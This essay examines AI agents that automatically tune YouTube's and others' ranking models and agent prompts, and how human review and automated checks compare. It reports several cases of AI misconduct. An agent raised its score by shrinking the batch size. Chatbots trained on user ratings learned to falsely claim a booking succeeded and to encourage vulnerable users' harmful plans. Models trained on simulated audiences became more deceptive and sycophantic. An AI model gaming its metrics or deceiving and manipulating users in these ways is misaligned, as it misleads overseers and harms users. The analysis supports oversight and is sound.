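YouTube ranks the videos on its watch page with a model that estimates the long-term value of showing each one. To improve this model, Wang and colleagues built an offline agent and an online agent on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agents share an experiment journal, which lists every configuration tried, its score on stored data and any results from live users.

The offline agent writes the proposals. It starts a new run every day and, every five minutes, suggests changes, launches training jobs or scores finished ones. Each proposal contains a short explanation and an edit, which typically covers about ten lines in a file of about a thousand. When the team asked the language model for the whole file instead, it left out settings that should have stayed the same.

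It also began to make things up when its prompt contained too much of the codebase, at around 400,000 tokens. The team therefore split the work into three roles, each with its own instructions and tools:

- The optimizer role changes the training algorithm, which determines how the ranking model's weights respond to errors.
- The architecture role rewrites the structure of the neural network.
- The reward role rewrites the formula that scores what users do, and so changes what the ranking model learns to aim for.

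Once a day, the online agent reads the journal and ranks the configurations it predicts will do best with users. Software trains the top candidates, gives them live traffic and adds the results to the journal. A candidate that falls out of the top group loses its traffic. The offline agent also reads these results, which steers it away from changes that scored well on stored data but failed with users.

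In an experiment with six runs of 70 ideas each, the agent found much better training settings with the journal's full history than with none. Wang and colleagues also call it critical to tell the language model that it is an expert engineer, but the evidence is weak because the margins of error with and without that instruction overlap almost completely. The agent tended to make tiny changes, such as raising a learning rate from 0.1 to 0.11, so the team told it to balance exploration, exploitation and innovation.

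People still supply the initial research idea, decide beforehand which metrics matter most and which guardrails apply, and review the final metrics. In the published prompt, a guardrail is a line of text telling the language model to keep a certain metric within 1%. A program that compared the measured value with the limit would be more dependable, since a language model can overlook an instruction in a long prompt.

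### Gains and costs

Wang and colleagues report seven improvements on the watch page. They don't name the two metrics, but one covers all of YouTube and the other covers only the watch page. 95% confidence intervals are in brackets.

| Role | Change | YouTube-level metric | Watch-page metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer | New training algorithm | +0.06% [+0.03, +0.09] | +0.12% |
| Optimizer | Training four times faster | −0.01% [−0.05, +0.03] | +0.06% |
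| Optimizer | Training twice as fast again | +0.01% [−0.03, +0.05] | +0.09% |
| Architecture | Gates that control how much of a signal passes through | +0.06% [+0.02, +0.11] | +0.14% |
| Architecture | Refined gates | −0.02% [−0.05, +0.01] | +0.12% |
| Reward | New reward formula | +0.05% [+0.02, +0.08] | +0.17% |
| Reward | New settings for the reward | +0.05% [+0.01, +0.08] | +0.21% |

Four of the seven significantly raised the YouTube-level metric. The two speed improvements together made training eight times faster without measurable harm. On a second part of YouTube with different data, the agents found two more improvements, and one raised the local metric by 1.1%.

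An experiment used to take an engineer between one and ten hours. It now takes no engineer time, so the agents can run about 100 a week instead of ten or fewer. The language model cost about $20,000 over six months, but that excludes the largest expense, the computing used to train candidates. Training a candidate takes the same amount of computing whether an engineer or an agent proposed it, so ten times as many candidates need ten times as much. In *MLE Agents* (2026), an agent tested seven changes to a large ranking model in each of 131 rounds, and a typical training job used 64 processors for three and a half hours.

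On average, the agents' improvements beat 64% of the manual launches of the previous six months on the YouTube-level metric and 73% on the watch-page metric. The agents also had many more attempts, so this doesn't show that they have better ideas than engineers. If both drew ideas of the same average quality and spread, the best of 100 would be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and the best of five only about 1.2. Whether the gain comes from better ideas or more of them may not matter to YouTube, but it matters to reviewers, because testing more ideas also produces more results that look good by chance.

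### Software that rewrites the objective

The optimizer and architecture roles are meant to improve the ranking model at a fixed task. A lower error on stored data means a better model, so the software can compare candidates directly. The reward role changes the task, so the software can't compare models this way. A model trained only to predict clicks will have a lower error than one trained to predict clicks and satisfaction because its task is easier.

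The reward role therefore works differently. It first queries user logs for patterns, such as whether videos that people share also hold viewers longer. It then writes new reward formulas based on what it finds, and software trains a model on each one. The software scores each model by how well its predictions match a behavior the company values, such as long watches. The best candidates go on to live tests.

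The old formula had the form $(A+B)\times C$, where $A$, $B$ and $C$ are signals that Wang and colleagues don't disclose. The agent multiplied it by a new factor $F$, based on whether the user is actively engaging with content on the site.

Suppose a concert video left playing in the background earned 10 points under the old formula, and a video whose viewer kept clicking and scrolling earned 8. If $F$ halves the reward for inactive viewing, the concert falls to 5 points and the ranking model learns to rank the other video higher. The change may be right if the first viewer had left the room, but someone who puts on a concert while cooking may be satisfied. Whether to count such viewing as success is a decision about the product's purpose, and Wang and colleagues write that the agent can "redefine the business logic of success".

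People still set the top-level metrics, and the new reward had to improve them in a live test. But someone who reads only those metrics can't tell how a reward improved them. One reward might produce a 0.05% gain in the YouTube-level metric by showing fewer videos to people who have left the room, and another might produce the same gain by showing more alarming videos.

Still, there is a good case for letting software search here. The team had around 100 signals and combinations to consider, and engineers working on rewards by hand often spent months in unpromising areas. They had also tried for several months, without success, to find reward settings that improved both metrics. The agent found a set of four in two weeks. It had no offline score to screen candidates, so it judged each one by testing it on live users.

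The new formula is also only a few lines long, so a product manager could read it before launch and ask how it would affect background listeners.

### RecEvolve and the smaller batch

*RecEvolve* (Pan, Rungta and colleagues, 2026) describes a second Google system in which agents changed what a model was trained to do. They worked on a two-tower model, which represents each user and each item as a list of numbers and retrieves the items that best match the user. One agent suggests ideas, another criticizes them and a third writes the code. The system keeps a change if it beats the best score so far by a set margin and keeps other metrics above their thresholds.

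The system completed 41 training runs in about two days and raised its main offline score, which rewards placing relevant items near the top, by about 20%. The largest gain came from giving more weight in training to items people had watched longer. In a live A/B test, the final model raised user satisfaction by 3.77%. Pan and colleagues don't explain how they measured satisfaction or give a margin of error.

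In a separate session, the agents raised the score without improving the model. They cut the batch size, the number of examples the model processes at once, from about 8,000 to 1,000. For each user, the model must pick the right item from the others in the batch, so a smaller batch makes the test easier. A model that guessed at random would put the right item in its top 50 about 0.6% of the time with 8,000 candidates and 5% of the time with 1,000. A person noticed the change and restored the earlier version.

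RecEvolve's automated loop ends with evaluation on stored data. Pan and colleagues describe people as "strategic observers and high-level innovators" but don't say who approved the live test or whether anyone had to approve a launch.

### Where other companies put the decision

*AutoLR* (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) describes a system for the Chinese company NetEase's gaming-community app. Agents read research papers, debate proposals, write code and evaluate the resulting models on stored data. Engineers choose which candidates enter live A/B tests, and people at a meeting called Launch Review decide which go to all users. Ordinary programs enforce the guardrails and check that a change doesn't alter the evaluation itself.

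Over several months, the system completed 1,586 evaluations, and nine Launch Reviews recorded gains with live users. The records don't fully connect offline candidates to the versions tested online, so an auditor couldn't always trace a launched change to the experiment that produced it.

Zhang and colleagues also found a weakness in the automated part. Because the check for random variation was switched off, a change had to pass the threshold in only one run to become the starting point for later changes. A useless change could therefore get in through a lucky result and be recorded as an improvement. They call this a KEEP ratchet, after the software's label for accepted changes. An A/B test against the model already in use would show whether the accumulated changes had helped, but by then many experiments may have built on the false improvements. *MLE Agents* guards against this by measuring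 random variation in every round.

Their long-term goal is to automate the live tests and the rollout too, though their plan still includes both human reviews.

At Kuaishou, an agent already judges live A/B tests, labeling each one KEEP, EXTEND or DISCARD. In three weeks, *AgentX* turned 374 ideas into 10 changes ready to launch. Its guardrails combine several business goals into one score, so a gain on one goal can offset a loss on another. A change that does moderate harm can still pass an exception review if its benefit is large enough. The people who handle these exceptions therefore mostly see cases where a large measured gain is the reason to accept some harm.

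### Agents that rewrite other agents' instructions

Cloud companies now sell similar tools to customers who run their own AI agents. Microsoft's *The agent optimization loop and how we built it in Foundry* gives the example of an agent that approves business trips. It let through a $4,800 trip without a vice president's approval because it never called its budget-checking tool. A developer could add a rule about expensive trips, but then the agent might start sending every emergency trip to a manager.

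Microsoft's Agent Optimizer automatically searches for agent instructions that fix one problem without causing another. A language model uses records of failed tasks to identify what went wrong and draft new instructions. The optimizer can also rewrite the descriptions of the agent's tools or switch the agent to another model. Software then runs every version on the same tasks and ranks the results. In an example from Microsoft's *Introducing Agent Optimizer in Foundry Agent Service* (2026), an AI travel agent's score rose from 0.60 to 0.92, and the share of tasks it passed rose from 71% to 100%.

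The customer can also have software write the tasks and scoring criteria. For a customer-support agent, the software wrote 15 tasks based on the agent's existing instructions. An agent that fails 18% of support requests still has a 5% chance of passing 15 randomly chosen ones, so a perfect score on 15 tasks is weak evidence that an agent is reliable. The test may well also omit any type of request that the instructions don't cover.

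Brady (2026), in *What's new in Microsoft Foundry*, writes that Agent Optimizer "never changes a production agent automatically". A developer compares the old and new instructions and their scores, then decides whether to approve the change. Microsoft says it requires this review because it has seen proposed fixes pass the tests but make the agent worse on requests the tests didn't cover. The change is usually written in plain sentences, so the developer can read all of it. But approving it takes only a couple of commands, so a customer in a hurry could presumably have a script run them.

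Approval also comes too late to prevent harm during testing. Microsoft's *Turn Agent Insights into Improvements* warns that the tests run the agent's real tools. If those tools are connected to a live database, an unapproved candidate could change a customer's order. Microsoft advises using read-only access or separate test systems.

Once a developer approves a Foundry candidate, it replaces the old version for everyone. Microsoft says it is building a way to try candidates on part of the traffic first. Amazon's cloud division already lets customers do this with A/B tests on live traffic, and requires their approval before any recommendation ships, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore launches capabilities for optimizing agent performance in preview* (2026). InfoQ's *Datadog Brings Production Experimentation to AI Agent Observability* (2026) reports that the monitoring company Datadog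 has also added live experiments on AI agents.

*From traces to experiments*, by Virani, Goetz-Weiss and Silva, explains how such an experiment works at Datadog. In their example, a support agent writes poor summaries of conversations with more than 15 messages, and customers reopen 12% of those tickets, twice the usual rate. The team first tries a new prompt on stored conversations. If the summaries improve enough, it runs an A/B test with a success metric, guardrails for speed and cost, and a decision rule fixed in advance.

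These tests can take a long time for a small company. By the standard sample-size formula, detecting a fall in reopened tickets from 12% to 9% takes about 1,900 long conversations for each version. At 100 such conversations a day, the test would last more than five weeks. Such a company has to rely more on the offline scores and on the developer who reads the new instructions.

### Reading the metrics or reading the change

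The systems differ in what they leave to people:

| System | Who chooses what to try on live users | Who approves a full release |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube's two agents | The online agent | A person reviews the final metrics |
| RecEvolve | Not stated | Not stated |
| AutoLR | Engineers | People at Launch Review |
| Foundry's Agent Optimizer | Nobody, as there is no live trial yet | The customer's developer |
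| AWS AgentCore | The customer | The customer |

Reviewing a test's metrics is useful because a person may notice that a gain is suspiciously large or that two metrics don't fit together. But metrics alone can hide a problem, as they did when RecEvolve's score rose with a smaller batch. A reviewer had to know that the batch size had changed and that the score depended on it to recognize the problem. Banning changes to the batch size wouldn't be a good substitute for checking what the agent changed, because YouTube's agents also adjusted it as part of the work that made training eight times faster.

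A live test would probably have exposed the trick as well, since shrinking the training batch doesn't make real users' choices any easier. Live metrics are harder to game this way than offline scores, but Bing's broken search results and the flattering version of ChatGPT still scored better on them.

One engineer could read every change before it launches, because few experiments end in a launch. Wang and colleagues list nine improvements across the two parts of YouTube. At half an hour each, they would take less than five hours to read, and one engineer could still keep up if the agents launched several times as many. The usual argument that there are too many changes to read is therefore a poor reason to launch one that nobody has read, especially if it rewrites the reward. The argument is stronger for experiments, since reading 100 a week would take 50 hours, more than one person's working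 week. It is reasonable to give each experiment a small share of traffic before anyone reads it, provided that automatic limits protect the users in the test.

The developers of these systems expect people's work to change. Wang and colleagues predict that engineers will concentrate on guardrails, ethical constraints and the long-term vision. Zhang and colleagues report that this has partly happened at NetEase, where engineers now spend less time running experiments and more time setting objectives, defining protected metrics and supervising the system.

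This division of labor is reasonable for harms that people already know how to measure, because a guardrail applies to every candidate at any hour, while a tired reviewer can miss some. But people often learn which guardrails they need by investigating particular changes. Bing's team made sessions per user a key metric after working out why a bug had raised revenue, and OpenAI promised tests for sycophancy after releasing a model that flattered users. An engineer who never looks at individual changes will have fewer chances to notice an unmeasured harm before users do.

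## What a metric selects when nobody inspects the change

A person who reviews a change can do four things. They can notice that the numbers are wrong, as Skype's team did when a bug seemed to raise ratings by 8%. They can learn why the change worked, which helps the company decide what to try next. They can object to something the metric doesn't measure, such as a chatbot starting to flatter people. They can also be accountable for the decision and have to explain it if it turns out badly.

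Software can do much of the error checking, and a company that no longer learns why its changes work mostly harms itself. But when no reviewer can object to a change or be held answerable for it, the harm may fall on users or outsiders and never appear in the company's metrics. Some of the evidence comes from simulations with invented users, where researchers can see exactly what the algorithm did. The rest comes from live products with real users, where outsiders rarely know how the algorithm works.

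### Changing the audience

If a news site judges its software by how accurately it predicts clicks, the software can improve its score by making better predictions or by changing the audience so that clicks become easier to predict, for instance by driving away readers with unusual tastes. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, used simulations to study when software ends up changing its audience.

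Training a recommender only on immediate reward, such as today's click, should keep it from learning to change what readers will want next month, because it gets no credit for later clicks. But this precaution can fail if a second program compares several such recommenders and keeps the best ones.

In one test, a learner repeatedly chooses to "defect" or "cooperate", and its reward depends on its current choice and its previous one:

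| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

The learner gets 0.5 more by defecting now, whatever it did last time. Over many rounds, though, a learner that always cooperates averages 0 and one that always defects averages −0.5. Cooperating is like influencing users today in a way that raises reward later. A learner trained only on the current reward should defect, and with ordinary training it did.

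The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly adjusts the training settings. In large populations, the learners often cooperated, although the reward had not changed. A learner that happened to cooperate had improved its own position by the time of the comparison, so the selection step copied it.

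Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site. Showing an article made readers more interested in its topic, and readers who didn't care for the top article became less likely to return. Over 20 runs, selecting among 20 learners produced accurate predictions sooner than ordinary training did. It also changed readers' interests faster and further, and changed the mix of readers faster.

The researchers built these effects on readers into the simulation, so it can't show how strongly a real news feed changes people. Among learners with accuracy below 60%, selection was associated with less change than ordinary training. But the setup resembles common practice. YouTube's online agent also compares several trained models and keeps those that perform best with users. An A/B test that keeps each user on one variant gives every candidate its own audience to influence, although a test of a week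 or two leaves little time for tastes to change.

Rotating the learners among different environments, so that none benefited from its own earlier influence, largely removed the problem in the simple tests but didn't work well on the simulated news site.

### Chatbots trained on thumbs-up ratings

A chatbot can learn to treat users differently depending on how easy they are to win over. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They took a small Meta chatbot that already had safety training and had other language models play users and rate its replies, then trained it on those ratings over several rounds.

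In one scenario, users asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error they couldn't see. They tended to give a bad rating if the chatbot mentioned the error, so it learned to say the booking had succeeded. In another, users talked about wanting to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and rated the chatbot well if it supported them, so it learned to encourage them.

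Most real people probably wouldn't reward such encouragement, so the team also ran versions in which only some users did. Even when just 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to recognize them from the conversation and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

A reviewer who reads conversations at random could easily miss this. If 2% of users are susceptible, a sample of 100 conversations would include two of them on average, with a 13% chance of including none. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language didn't reveal it either, since the chatbot trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as the original.

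The team tried to fix the problem by having another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking scenario the chatbot stopped lying about success and learned to talk people out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather. Adding ordinary safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even though they made up as much as 75% of the training data in some runs. It did improve the chatbot's scores on the standard tests, so a company that relied on those scores would have thought the fix had worked.

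These users were designed to be exploitable, so the results show what training can produce, not how often it does. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, offer some evidence from real users of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They had software classify 1.5 million conversations by whether the chatbot might be distorting someone's beliefs, value judgments or actions. A severe risk of distorted beliefs, the most common severe type, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. But among conversations with user feedback, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than the baseline.

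This pattern is observational, so it doesn't show that training on ratings caused the risky replies. Sharma and colleagues also point out that people may just want to defer to someone. Still, a company that trained on these ratings would reward some of the conversations it should worry about. Later complaints might not correct the mistake, since most users who had acted on a conspiracy theory the chatbot endorsed still believed it.

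El and Zou (2025) found a similar pattern in simulations of other kinds of competition. In *Moloch's Bargain*, they trained language models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 7.5% increase in social media engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation, even though the models had explicit instructions to stay truthful.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a mathematical condition under which training on people's preferences makes flattery worse, which is that flattering answers are overrepresented among the highly rated answers the model could already give. But such training may not be the only cause. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier studies disagree about whether models are sycophantic before this training begins.

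### Meta's live tests

Meta's experiments with real users found milder effects. In the test where Love reactions rose by 28%, Han and colleagues found the word "bye" in 0.72% of the original model's messages, 2.0% of messages from the model trained with a small weight on hearts, and 2.8% from the one trained with a large weight. In the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to have a heart. Both models trained to earn hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. The model with the large weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish.

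The goodbyes probably explain little of the increase in hearts. Hearts are so rare that a 28% increase means only 28 more per 100,000 messages. Goodbyes rose by about 2,080 per 100,000. If a goodbye doubles the chance of a heart, the extra goodbyes would account for only about two of the 28 extra hearts.

Most of the rest presumably came from the bubblier tone. The largest gains were in conversations about relationships, role-play and companionship. Repeated goodbyes are plainly a fault, but the tone is harder to judge. The model with the large weight scored 16% lower on Meta's own measure of helpfulness. Hearts don't measure whether someone asking for relationship advice is better off with a more cheerful, less helpful chatbot. Warmth can also make a model less accurate. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that this training raised the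 rate of wrong answers by about 7.6 percentage points on ordinary prompts, and by 11.0 points when the user had stated a belief.

Han and colleagues say that looking for such changes by reading messages is "not scalable". They suggest using predicted hearts to help decide which models to release, because the predictions closely matched the real reactions to ten earlier models. They would also check the models for helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

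Meta pursued engagement more directly with the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes eight models that the company released for these characters between August 2024 and April 2025. In week-long A/B tests, seven of the eight raised engagement, and the largest increase was 19.4% in activity per active user.

The eighth, version 12, reduced activity per active user by 2.9%, the kind of failure these tests can catch. During development, a reward model had scored its replies to real users' messages above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with a win rate of 50% to 65% for successful versions. On messages from internal testers, its win rate was only 43.7%. Training had improved version 12's scores from the reward model without making it more engaging. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning sign.

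The A/B test exposed version 12 because people used it less. It couldn't have exposed a model that people used more than was good for them, because that model would have counted as a success. People reviewed each release for safety, and the team kept a growing list of habits to watch for, such as emoji and stock phrases. But engagement was the stated goal, so a reviewer who thought a model was too engaging would have been objecting to the project's goal.

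### Prices that rise without an agreement

Sometimes the metric leaves out the people who are harmed. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, simulated two competing shops that each used a bandit to set a product's price. The arms were prices from $0.10 to $1.00, and the reward was the shop's own profit. Neither bandit took the other shop's price into account.

The product cost nothing to supply, and at a price $p$ each shop sold

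$$0.48 - 0.9\,p + 0.6\,p'$$

units per round, where $p'$ is the competitor's price. The competitive price is $0.40, at which neither shop could earn more by changing its price alone. A single owner of both shops would charge $0.80. The researchers ran each simulation for 2 million rounds and recorded the final prices:

| Random variation in profit per round | Median price with UCB | Median price with epsilon-greedy |
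|---|---|---|
| Up to $10 either way | $0.47 | $0.42 |
| Up to $1 either way | $0.64 | $0.41 |
| Up to $0.10 either way | $0.75 | $0.41 |

The high prices came from the two shops experimenting at the same time. Suppose both charge $0.75 and earn about 19 cents a round. If only one cut its price to $0.50, it would earn 24 cents by winning customers from the other. If both cut to $0.50 in the same round, each would earn only 16.5 cents. UCB doesn't choose at random, so when profits vary little, two UCB bandits with similar histories tend to try the same prices at the same time. Each then records that the lower price earns less. Epsilon-greedy explores at random, so when one shop tries a lower price, the other usually keeps its price the same, and the first shop discovers the extra profit.

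At $0.75, customers pay nearly twice the competitive price and buy 29% less, while each shop earns 33% more. A manager who checked either bandit would see good profits and no contact with the competitor, and would have no error to correct and little commercial reason to object. A manager who wanted to know why the high price was best might lower the price at that shop alone and find that it earned more, so in this case customers could benefit if a manager investigated the results.

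Hansen and colleagues looked for signs of this in prices for 830 products on Amazon. Where demand seemed steadiest, judging by the flow of new reviews, the top two sellers tended to charge more relative to the other sellers. That fits the simulation, but the researchers didn't know the sellers' costs or which of them used bandits.

Later work suggests that the result depends on how the sellers experiment. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) studies sellers that experiment only at the start, then repeatedly estimate demand and set the price that looks best. Their prices rise above the competitive level even though they experiment independently. In related studies that the paper discusses, sellers that kept varying their prices independently ended up at competitive prices.

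It is also unclear whom to hold responsible. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) warns against treating every high price as collusion, because collusion requires several firms to sustain the price jointly. In the simulation, customers pay higher prices although nobody agreed to raise them.

A regulator could audit the algorithms, but *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) reports that one such audit can miss high prices when the auditor doesn't know the sellers' true costs. With the demand formula above, $0.75 would be the competitive price if the product cost each shop about $0.47 to supply, so an auditor who believed that was the cost would find nothing wrong.

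### Job ads that reached mostly men

Facebook's ad system shows how hard it can be to say who made a decision. An advertiser chooses an audience and a budget, and Facebook's software decides which members of that audience see the ad, partly by predicting who will find it relevant. For *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali, Korolova and colleagues spent more than $8,500 on real ads to see who the software would show them to.

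Researchers advertised 11 types of job on Facebook at the same time, with the same target audience, budget and bidding strategy. They never asked Facebook to favor either sex or any race. In the most extreme cases, the audience for lumber jobs was 90% male and 72% white, the audience for supermarket cashier jobs was 85% female, and the audience for taxi jobs was 75% Black. The race figures are estimates based on voter records.

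The skew could arise without any difference in how users reacted. The team took pictures stereotypically appealing to men or to women and made them almost completely transparent, so that people saw only a white square. When the ads targeted all US users, 58% of those who saw the ones with hidden "male" pictures were men, compared with 44% for the hidden "female" ones. Since nobody could see the difference, Facebook's software must have been analyzing the pictures and predicting who would be interested.

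Ali and colleagues can't say how job ads are distributed in general, and they don't consider every skew wrong. Showing cosmetics ads mostly to women is unlikely to break the law, but US law prohibits discrimination in advertising jobs and housing. The advertiser had asked for a broad audience, and the software selected people likely to click, so there was no instruction to find or person to question, as there would have been if an employee had typed "show this job to men". The people who missed a job ad had no way of knowing that it existed. The experiments contradict Facebook's argument in court that advertisers were "wholly responsible for deciding where, how, and when to publish their ads".

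The law made Meta, Facebook's parent company, answerable for a pattern in ad delivery that no employee had chosen. In 2022, the company settled a discrimination case with the US Justice Department and agreed to change how it delivers housing ads. It introduced its Variance Reduction System to balance the audiences that actually see them.

*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) tested the new system with real ads and found that it reduced the disparities but raised the cost of reaching each person, so the same budget reached fewer people. The evaluation also found an approach that reached more people in every group at a lower cost. The settlement counts how often an ad appears, not how many people see it. If 100 men each see an ad once and 50 women each see it twice, the counts are equal, although half as many women learned of the home.

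### Arguments for removing the reviewer

One argument for removing reviewers is that they also approve harmful changes. For example, OpenAI's staff launched the flattering version of ChatGPT after some testers said it felt off. This argument is convincing when reviewers are judged by the metric, because they will tend to approve what a program would, only more slowly. It is weaker when reviewers can stop a launch for other reasons. OpenAI's testers gave the company a reason to hesitate, which it would not have had under a rule that automatically launched every winning variant.

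Nobody could review personalized ads one by one, and it wouldn't help much if someone could. Showing an ad for a lumber job to one man isn't wrong in itself, and the skew appears only when someone adds up the results by sex and race, as Ali and colleagues did. In the simulation by Williams and colleagues, by contrast, anyone who read the replies to susceptible users would have seen that many were harmful. The difficulty was finding them, so a reviewer would need conversations selected for signs of risk as well as a random sample.

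Supporters of automation can also argue that a written reward can be inspected, unlike a reviewer's taste. Meta's researchers could see how much each weight on Love reactions reduced helpfulness, while an editor who favors cheerful stories may not be aware of the preference. Software is also easier to test. Ali and colleagues could submit the same ad with different pictures and compare the audiences, whereas a newspaper's advertising manager would probably notice the experiment and might act differently.

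Reading the reward works well for finding harm that comes from what it counts or how it weights each part, but less well for finding harm that comes from how the software raises the reward. Krueger and colleagues say that a metric specifies the ends but not the means. In their simulated news site, readers' interests changed more with selection than without it, even though the measure of accuracy was the same. The pricing bandits were rewarded for profit, an ordinary goal for a shop. Switching from epsilon-greedy to UCB raised the price from $0.41 to $0.75 while the reward stayed the same, so an auditor would have had to study the learning algorithm and the competitor's as well.

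A written reward also doesn't determine who has to defend the results, but a company can give someone that responsibility without asking them to approve every choice. Facebook, for example, could have required the person who approved the goal for its ad delivery to explain who was seeing the job ads. Asking an employee to sign off on thousands of changes without time to examine them would give the company someone to blame without protecting its users.

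## Checks that can replace review of each change

If a company holds someone responsible for an algorithm's results, that person has to learn about bad results while there is still time to act. They could review every change, but a product that updates hundreds of times a day needs other methods. Checks can catch many of the errors a reviewer would catch and flag some of the changes a reviewer would object to, but they rarely show why a change worked.

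### Limits on what the software may do

The simplest check is for people to write down the permitted actions or the range for each setting, and for the software to discard any choice outside them before users see it. MSN's editors set this kind of limit when they locked a story in place. The limit holds for every version of the model, whatever reward it optimizes. In the pricing simulation, a cap of $0.50 would have kept both shops' prices from drifting up to $0.75.

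Someone has to know where to set the limit. A $0.50 price cap suits a product that costs nothing to supply, but if the cost rose to $0.47, the cap would leave each shop a margin of at most three cents.

Limits also miss harm that comes from a pattern of permitted actions, such as the skewed audiences for Facebook's job ads. For a chatbot, nobody can list all the acceptable replies. A program can reject a broken tool call, but it can't easily tell a needless clarifying question from a useful one.

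### Checking the experiment itself

A company that ships changes automatically also depends on sound experiments. Some mistakes are visible in the code before an experiment starts. *PlanAlyzer* (Tosch, Bakshy and colleagues, 2019) describes a tool that reads experiments written in PlanOut, Facebook's language for specifying them, without running them. The tool looks for flaws such as a probability accidentally set to zero, and lists which groups an analyst can validly compare.

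One example in the PlanAlyzer paper is a test of video quality that gives the higher quality to 10% of users in India and Brazil and to 50% in the United States and Canada. Suppose each pair of countries has 1,000 users, that people in the first pair watch 40% of the average video and people in the second pair 60%, and that quality makes no difference. Pooling everyone gives 56.7% for high quality and 47.1% for low, a gap of almost ten points that comes entirely from where the users live. PlanAlyzer would list a comparison of high and low quality within each pair of countries. It would omit that comparison if the code never recorded which pair each user was in.

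Facebook's staff had already vetted the scripts, so few natural errors remained, and the researchers planted some to test the tool. It found 92% of these, and 92% of its warnings were correct. Accidental errors may be harder to find than planted ones.

*Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (Chen, Liu and Xu, 2018) describes how LinkedIn looks for other faults that appear only once users arrive. To get a clearer signal, LinkedIn often analyzes only the users who reached the changed part of the site. About 10% of these analyses used to be biased because the change had affected which users were counted.

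The software compares each group's size with its planned size. It squares each difference, divides the square by the planned size and adds up the results. If a planned even split of 20,000 users produces groups of 10,200 and 9,800, the statistic is $200^2/10{,}000 + 200^2/10{,}000 = 8$. Chance alone would produce a value at least that high about once in 200 tests, so something is probably wrong.

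To help find the cause, the software then repeats the test on everyone who was eligible, on first-time and returning users separately, and on the users entered by each part of the code that can add people to the experiment. If only the returning users are out of balance, the change has probably affected who comes back or who gets counted on a second visit. These steps shorten diagnosis from weeks to hours.

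Some causes are hard to guess. LinkedIn once tested job recommendations on members who weren't actively looking for work. The better algorithm got people to click on more jobs, so a separate program reclassified some of them as active job seekers, which removed them from the test. In another test, a promotion disappeared after a user had clicked on it or seen it more than twice. The code checked for this before recording the user as part of the experiment, so active users dropped out of the treatment group's results while similar users stayed in the control group's. The promotion looked worse than it was until engineers changed the order of the two steps.

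LinkedIn's software also flags effects that fade as the novelty wears off. It fits a curve to the daily effects from the first week, then checks that the curve fits well and moves in one direction, and that the largest and smallest effects differ significantly. In most flagged cases, the experimenters hadn't expected a novelty effect. The software can wrongly flag a test that starts on a weekend, because weekend and weekday users may respond differently.

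None of these checks would catch the shop's double-counted purchases, because that bug leaves the groups the same size and its effect doesn't fade. The shop would still have to check its payment records.

### Guardrails with automatic rollback

A company can also release an update to a small share of users and have software monitor the guardrail metrics, returning those users to the previous version if a metric passes its limit. Microsoft's Decision Service offered the fast comparisons that such a rollback needs. The method works at night and is good at catching sudden failures, such as a page that no longer loads or a collapse in purchases.

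Adding more guardrails produces more false alarms. With 20 independent guardrails that each go off wrongly 5% of the time, 64% of harmless updates would set off at least one. Reducing that to 5% means lowering each guardrail's false alarm rate to about 0.26%, which lets more harmful updates through. Spotify's rule for A/B tests is safer because it requires evidence that rules out a large drop, but a model that updates every five hours may not collect enough data in time.

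Rollback restores the earlier software but can't undo effects that have already occurred, such as an e-mail that was sent or a decision that someone made on a chatbot's advice. If the model learns from its users, data from the bad period can also carry the fault into the next version unless engineers remove that data. The previous version may have the same problem, as OpenAI found when it replaced a flattering model with an earlier one that also flattered users.

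### Tests before deployment, and a year of small losses

An evaluation suite is a collection of tests that a new version must pass before any user sees it, like the automated tests that Cursor runs on each checkpoint. Engineers can add a test after every incident so that the same fault can't easily return. The suite misses any fault it doesn't test for, which is how OpenAI came to release a sycophantic model. It also becomes less informative if developers keep adjusting the model until it passes the same tests, so some tests should be new each time.

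The choice of comparison matters as much as the choice of tests. Suppose a chatbot gets a new version every day, and each one is 0.1% less accurate than the one before. The company blocks any version that is more than 1% worse than the previous day's, and nobody watches the longer trend. Every version passes. After a year, accuracy is at

$$0.999^{365} \approx 0.69$$

of its original level, so the chatbot has lost 31% without setting off an alarm. If the company had compared each version with the first one, the same 1% limit would have blocked the eleventh update.

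Measurement error makes the daily comparison even weaker. If 80% of the answers were correct at the start, detecting one day's loss takes about 4 million test answers from each version, according to the standard sample-size formula. Detecting a month's accumulated loss takes about 4,600, and detecting a year's takes a few dozen.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated this kind of decline in a program that diagnoses patients. They tracked its sensitivity, the share of sick patients it detects, and its specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. At each of 200 steps, the manufacturer proposed an update that made one measure 2.5 percentage points worse and the other 1.25 points better, alternating which measure got worse. An update could pass if it improved one measure and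 didn't lower the other by more than 5 points.

| What each update had to match | Final sensitivity | Final specificity |
|---|---|---|
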